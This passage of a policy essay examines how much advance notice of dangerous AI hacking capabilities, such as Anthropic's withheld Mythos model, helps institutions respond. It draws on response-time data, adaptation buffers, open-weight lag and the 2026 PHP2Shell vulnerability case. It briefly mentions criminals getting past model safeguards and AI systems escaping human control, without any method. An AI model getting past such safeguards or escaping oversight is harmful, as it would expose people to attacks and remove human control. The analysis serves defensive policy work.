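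There were also grounds to suspect marketing, because a model said to be too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its maker. The leaked draft was laid out like a web page for a product launch, with headings and a publication date. The same files described a retreat at an English country house where the heads of European companies would try unreleased versions of Claude.

Holding the model back also cost Anthropic sales, which makes the warning more credible than words alone. The leaked draft weakens this evidence because it described Mythos as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic may not have been able to sell it widely that spring anyway. The $100 million in credits was a real commitment, though credits cost a company less to provide than their face value.

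A better reason to believe Anthropic is that others could check its claims. AISI tested the model independently. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of its reports on flaws that it hadn't yet disclosed. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing the text changes the code. Once a flaw has been repaired, Anthropic can publish the original report, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from April, which shows that the company didn't invent the discovery afterwards to justify its warning.

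Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was among those accused of alarmism. Wiblin thought there was a 50% chance that Mythos's abilities had been overstated, but argued that this mattered less than the critics thought, because society needs to respond to what AI can do and how fast it is improving, whichever company is ahead. If GPT-5.5 really was as good as Mythos, two companies had the ability and it would spread sooner, which would make the warning more urgent.

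This is a good defence of the general warning, and Epoch AI's trend line supports it, since on that trend a model with Mythos's abilities would have arrived by about November anyway. It's a weaker defence of particular claims. Wiblin withdrew the claim that Mythos could "break into almost any computer on Earth", because finding serious flaws in a system isn't the same as combining enough of them to get in. Someone who believed that claim might have concluded that defence was hopeless, rather than installing updates and tightening access controls, as the general warning implied and much as AISI recommended.

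### Whether attacks increased

If the warning had failed badly, attacks should have risen after the launch of Fable, a public model of the same class. In October, Epoch AI compared polls it had run with Ipsos in June and September and found no detectable increase since the launch in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents.

The polls suggest that there was no large, rapid rise in attacks on ordinary people, but they can't show a small one. Suppose each poll had asked 1,000 people and 10% had reported an incident in June. Chance alone could easily move the September figure by 2.6 points either way, so a real increase to 12% might go unnoticed. The polls also asked individuals, who may not know about an attack on their bank or employer.

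The result also cannot show that Glasswing worked. Attacks might have stayed level because partners repaired their software, Fable's safeguards held, criminals were slow to change their methods, or the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws found through Glasswing would otherwise have been discovered and used by attackers.

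The September poll also came before a freely downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview was likely to exist. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, which would put that equivalent in October or November. Until then, most criminals would have had to get past the safeguards on someone else's model.

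## Whether institutions use the warning they get

US officials had known about Mythos for at least two months when they abruptly restricted a model of the same class in June 2026. Notice is worth little to an institution that has no plan for using it. It is also worth little if the response takes longer than the notice lasts:

usable time = notice − response time

Response time runs from when an institution learns of a capability to when its defence is working. If response time is longer than warning time, the defence arrives too late by the difference.

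### How long institutions take to respond

The developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, learned on 11 August 2026 of a working attack and released a repair on 21 October, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The repair took 71 days, with several people working on it full time.

Website owners and other users then have to install the repair. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank report on the model, cites a survey of 150 respondents at organisations that run industrial systems such as power grids. Only 15% of the organisations installed repairs at least monthly, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often. An organisation that updates every 90 days waits 45 days on average to install a new repair, which brings the total to about 116 days.

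Officials can write guidance about as fast as PHP's developers wrote their repair, if given a deadline. President Trump's June 2026 order gave US agencies 60 days to design the framework for frontier models, and the White House said they finished on time. Without a deadline, guidance can take much longer. The European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models in July 2025, 351 days after the AI Act came into force. Legislation is usually slower still. The EU's rules for those models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

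The table shows how three extra months of notice would change each result.

| Response | Response time | Usable time with 1 month's notice | Usable time with 4 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP's developers release a repair | 71 days | −1.3 months | +1.7 months |
| An organisation that updates quarterly installs it | 116 days | −2.8 months | +0.2 months |
| US agencies write a framework | 60 days | −1 month | +2 months |
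| The European Commission writes guidelines | 351 days | −10.5 months | −7.5 months |
| EU legislation starts to apply | 32 months | −31 months | −28 months |

With three extra months, PHP's developers finish about seven weeks early instead of about six weeks late. The EU's legislators are more than two years late either way. If the harm is ongoing, a law that arrives 28 months late is still better than one that arrives 31 months late. But that assumes the legislators would start three months sooner, and the earlier law wouldn't help against a single attack.

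*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) says that AI companies can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. The table supports this claim for legislation, but less clearly for guidance.

Institutions can also gain usable time by responding faster. An organisation that updates monthly instead of quarterly waits about 15 days for its next update rather than 45, which is worth as much as an extra month's notice. It can switch without knowing anything about the next model. The obstacles are mostly practical. In the survey, 48% of respondents cited a lack of staff or expertise, and 47% worried about shutting down equipment.

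Attackers are exploiting disclosed flaws faster. IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. The latest figure may be too low, because attacks that take months to develop couldn't yet appear in the data. But even the 2025 figure of 23 days is much shorter than a quarterly update cycle.

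### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks society should plan around the limited time when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI but most criminals can't do it yet. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Training the best model gets more expensive each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but will find it much harder to keep a particular hacking ability away from everyone forever, because more and more people will be able to afford it. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

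She would lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models closed for a while, and researchers can bring its start forward by forecasting particular dangers better. She counts trials of how much a model helps people make biological weapons as one way to do this. Her suggestions for using the time include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from large cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. (She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.)

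*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case a year earlier. It describes adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, working out a response and putting it into practice, and defines resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. A response can help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. For hacking, that could mean prosecuting people who sell attack tools, repairing software and keeping good backups. Backups are useful even if the warning doesn't identify which flaw attackers will use.

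This approach depends on a long enough buffer, which nothing guarantees. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, and that several dangers could arrive at once. She limits her argument to misuse because she is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### The open-weight lag and when it starts

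The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of the buffer's length. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. For hacking, it put the gap at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Going by the response times in the table, four months is enough for PHP's developers to release a fix and barely enough for an organisation that updates quarterly to install it. Seven months would give that organisation about three months to spare, but would still be too short for the European Commission to produce its guidelines, let alone for legislation to pass.

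The lag doesn't measure how long everyone takes to get the ability. A criminal may need expensive servers to run a downloadable model that matches the frontier. Toner estimates that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. But a criminal who steals a closed model or gets past its safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one.

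The starting point for measuring warning time also matters. Epoch AI dates each model by its release, so the lag leaves out any time the developer spent using the model privately. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Helen Toner describes the buffer as starting when someone first demonstrates the capability. While a model stays secret, only the developer's buffer has started.

Suppose open developers would match a new model seven months after its creator first had it, if the creator released it immediately. The creator instead holds it back for three months. That might not slow the open developers at all, if they are making progress independently. It might slow them by the full three months, if they need to study the model or train on its outputs. The public's notice of the open version is then:

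| How much the open developers slow down | Notice if the creator hides the model, then releases it | Notice if the creator announces it at once, then releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 months | 7 months |
| By 1.5 months | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| By 3 months | 7 months | 10 months |

In this example, announcing the model early and delaying access always gives the public at least as much notice as hiding it, even if secrecy slows open developers by the full three months and withholding access doesn't slow them at all. Anthropic came close to this policy with Mythos Preview, which it announced but never put on general sale.

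### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, were a test of how institutions respond to a much shorter warning. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's server without a password.

PHP's own developers had the longest warning and wasted much of it. In 2024 one of them found signs of the underlying memory problem while fixing something else. Nobody could show a real attack that used it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking older software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". In terms of the adaptation cycle, the team had identified a risk but got stuck working out how to respond.

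The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 doesn't seem to have changed this, although the Foundation had PHP scanned with the model that year and created a security team in May. The repair became the top priority only on 11 August, when Calif, a security firm auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day.

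PHP's developers used private notice well. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the PHP project publishes source code, which others turn into the software people install. A fix therefore has to pass through Debian, Red Hat and other distributors. The developers gave distributors the fix early, helped adapt it for old PHP versions that the project no longer supported, and worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare, whose filters could protect sites that hadn't updated yet.

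The secret didn't quite last until the repair. The first known attack attempts came four days earlier, on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). They began 67 days after Calif's report, and the repair came 71 days after it, so the developers' usable time was 67 − 71 = −4 days.

On 20 October, screenshots of an attack tool spread online, and a security company publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. These leaks led PHP to release the fix a day early, on 21 October, according to Daubois (2026) in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*. One distributor, Chainguard, published fixed software more than six hours before the official release, which was risky for everyone else because attackers can study a fix to work out the flaws.

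Most website owners had about a day's warning, and it wasn't very useful. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the flaws' severity but wrong about most of the details, and left out the real temporary fix. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), the leaks turned a routine repair into an emergency. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that after the repair came out, server operators still spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and whether it had installed correctly.

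By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. The next day, Jones (2026) noted in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the security community was facing more scrutiny because the threat had been slow to appear.

More serious attacks soon followed. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. On 30 October, attackers began breaking into Israeli organisations through Check Point security gateways, and in some cases they destroyed data. From 2 November they attacked organisations around the world, but without the same destructive software (Jones, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways*).

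IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (2026) reports that the attacks began about a week after a fix was available. A week is enough for organisations that install urgent fixes immediately, but those that patch monthly would wait 15 days on average. The PHP2Shell fix was also incomplete, which led to one of the seven further critical flaws that PHP fixed in November, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

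On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether this had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Later attacks showed that the danger was real, but the mass hacks many people had feared did not happen in the first days. It's unclear how much the response helped, because nobody can tell whether the sites that limited access would otherwise have been hacked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the private preparation with protecting many servers, but also thinks people were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

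A warning of a day or a week can be useful if someone has already prepared a fix, or if people can take a quick and reversible step such as closing a website. Most of the useful work on PHP2Shell happened in the ten weeks before the public heard about it. We can't tell from this case whether short warnings lead to good legislation, because website owners could each install the fix on their own and no legislature had to assemble a majority to pass a law.

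### How lawmakers respond to sudden events

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how lawmakers respond to "focusing events", which are sudden, relatively rare events that cause or reveal harm and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that such events can push a problem up the agenda, but the effect depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use the attention.

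The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 ended a deadlock in Congress, which had argued about oil spill liability since the 1970s and passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later. In Birkland's study, hurricanes had less effect on long-term policy. They did enormous damage, but fewer organised groups were pushing for measures to reduce the damage from the next one.

An extreme shock that comes as a surprise gives lawmakers no warning, but they can respond much faster afterward. President Bush signed a law creating a federal agency for airport security 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, about as long as PHP's developers spent on their repair.

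In *Policy Overreaction* (2012), Moshe Maor, another political scientist, defines an overreaction as a policy whose social costs are not offset by its benefits, counting both actual and perceived costs and benefits. This makes overreaction partly a matter of opinion. If a precaution works, people may see no disaster and think the precaution was unnecessary. Maor has also written about underreaction, when policymakers respond too slowly or too weakly to a growing risk.

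These ideas help test two opposed claims about AI. Critics of secrecy say that surprise produces poor rules. A more cynical view is that institutions make rules only when they are surprised, so a long and orderly warning would achieve nothing.

Some evidence suggests that surprise produces poor rules, such as the New York City schools' short-lived ban on ChatGPT. But institutions can also overreact when they have warning. The June export controls followed months of notice, and if Anthropic's account is right, they look like an overreaction by Maor's definition. Nor does surprise always lead to a poor rule. The EU, for example, added its provisions on general-purpose AI to a bill it had been working on since before ChatGPT.

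People often seem to know about a problem for years and act only after a vivid event. PHP's developers did this in 2024, even though they were specialists with a much simpler decision to make than a parliament's. But rules don't always require a surprise. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without any comparable shock. California passed SB 53 in 2025 after an expert report, though legislators were more interested in AI by then because of ChatGPT.

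Events short of a disaster can also prompt action. Calif's working attack broke the deadlock over PHP before any known criminal use of the flaw. A public demonstration of a dangerous AI ability might likewise move legislators to act. The June executive order on frontier models came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't show that the announcement caused it.

Warning officials privately may be a poor way to get new laws. In Birkland's account, a focusing event is powerful partly because officials and the public learn of it together, which makes it harder for officials or companies to keep the problem off the agenda. A confidential briefing gives officials time to prepare but puts no public pressure on them to act.

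Legislators could still use a few months' notice to draft rules, even if they can't pass them in that time. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress could draw on more than a decade of work on liability.
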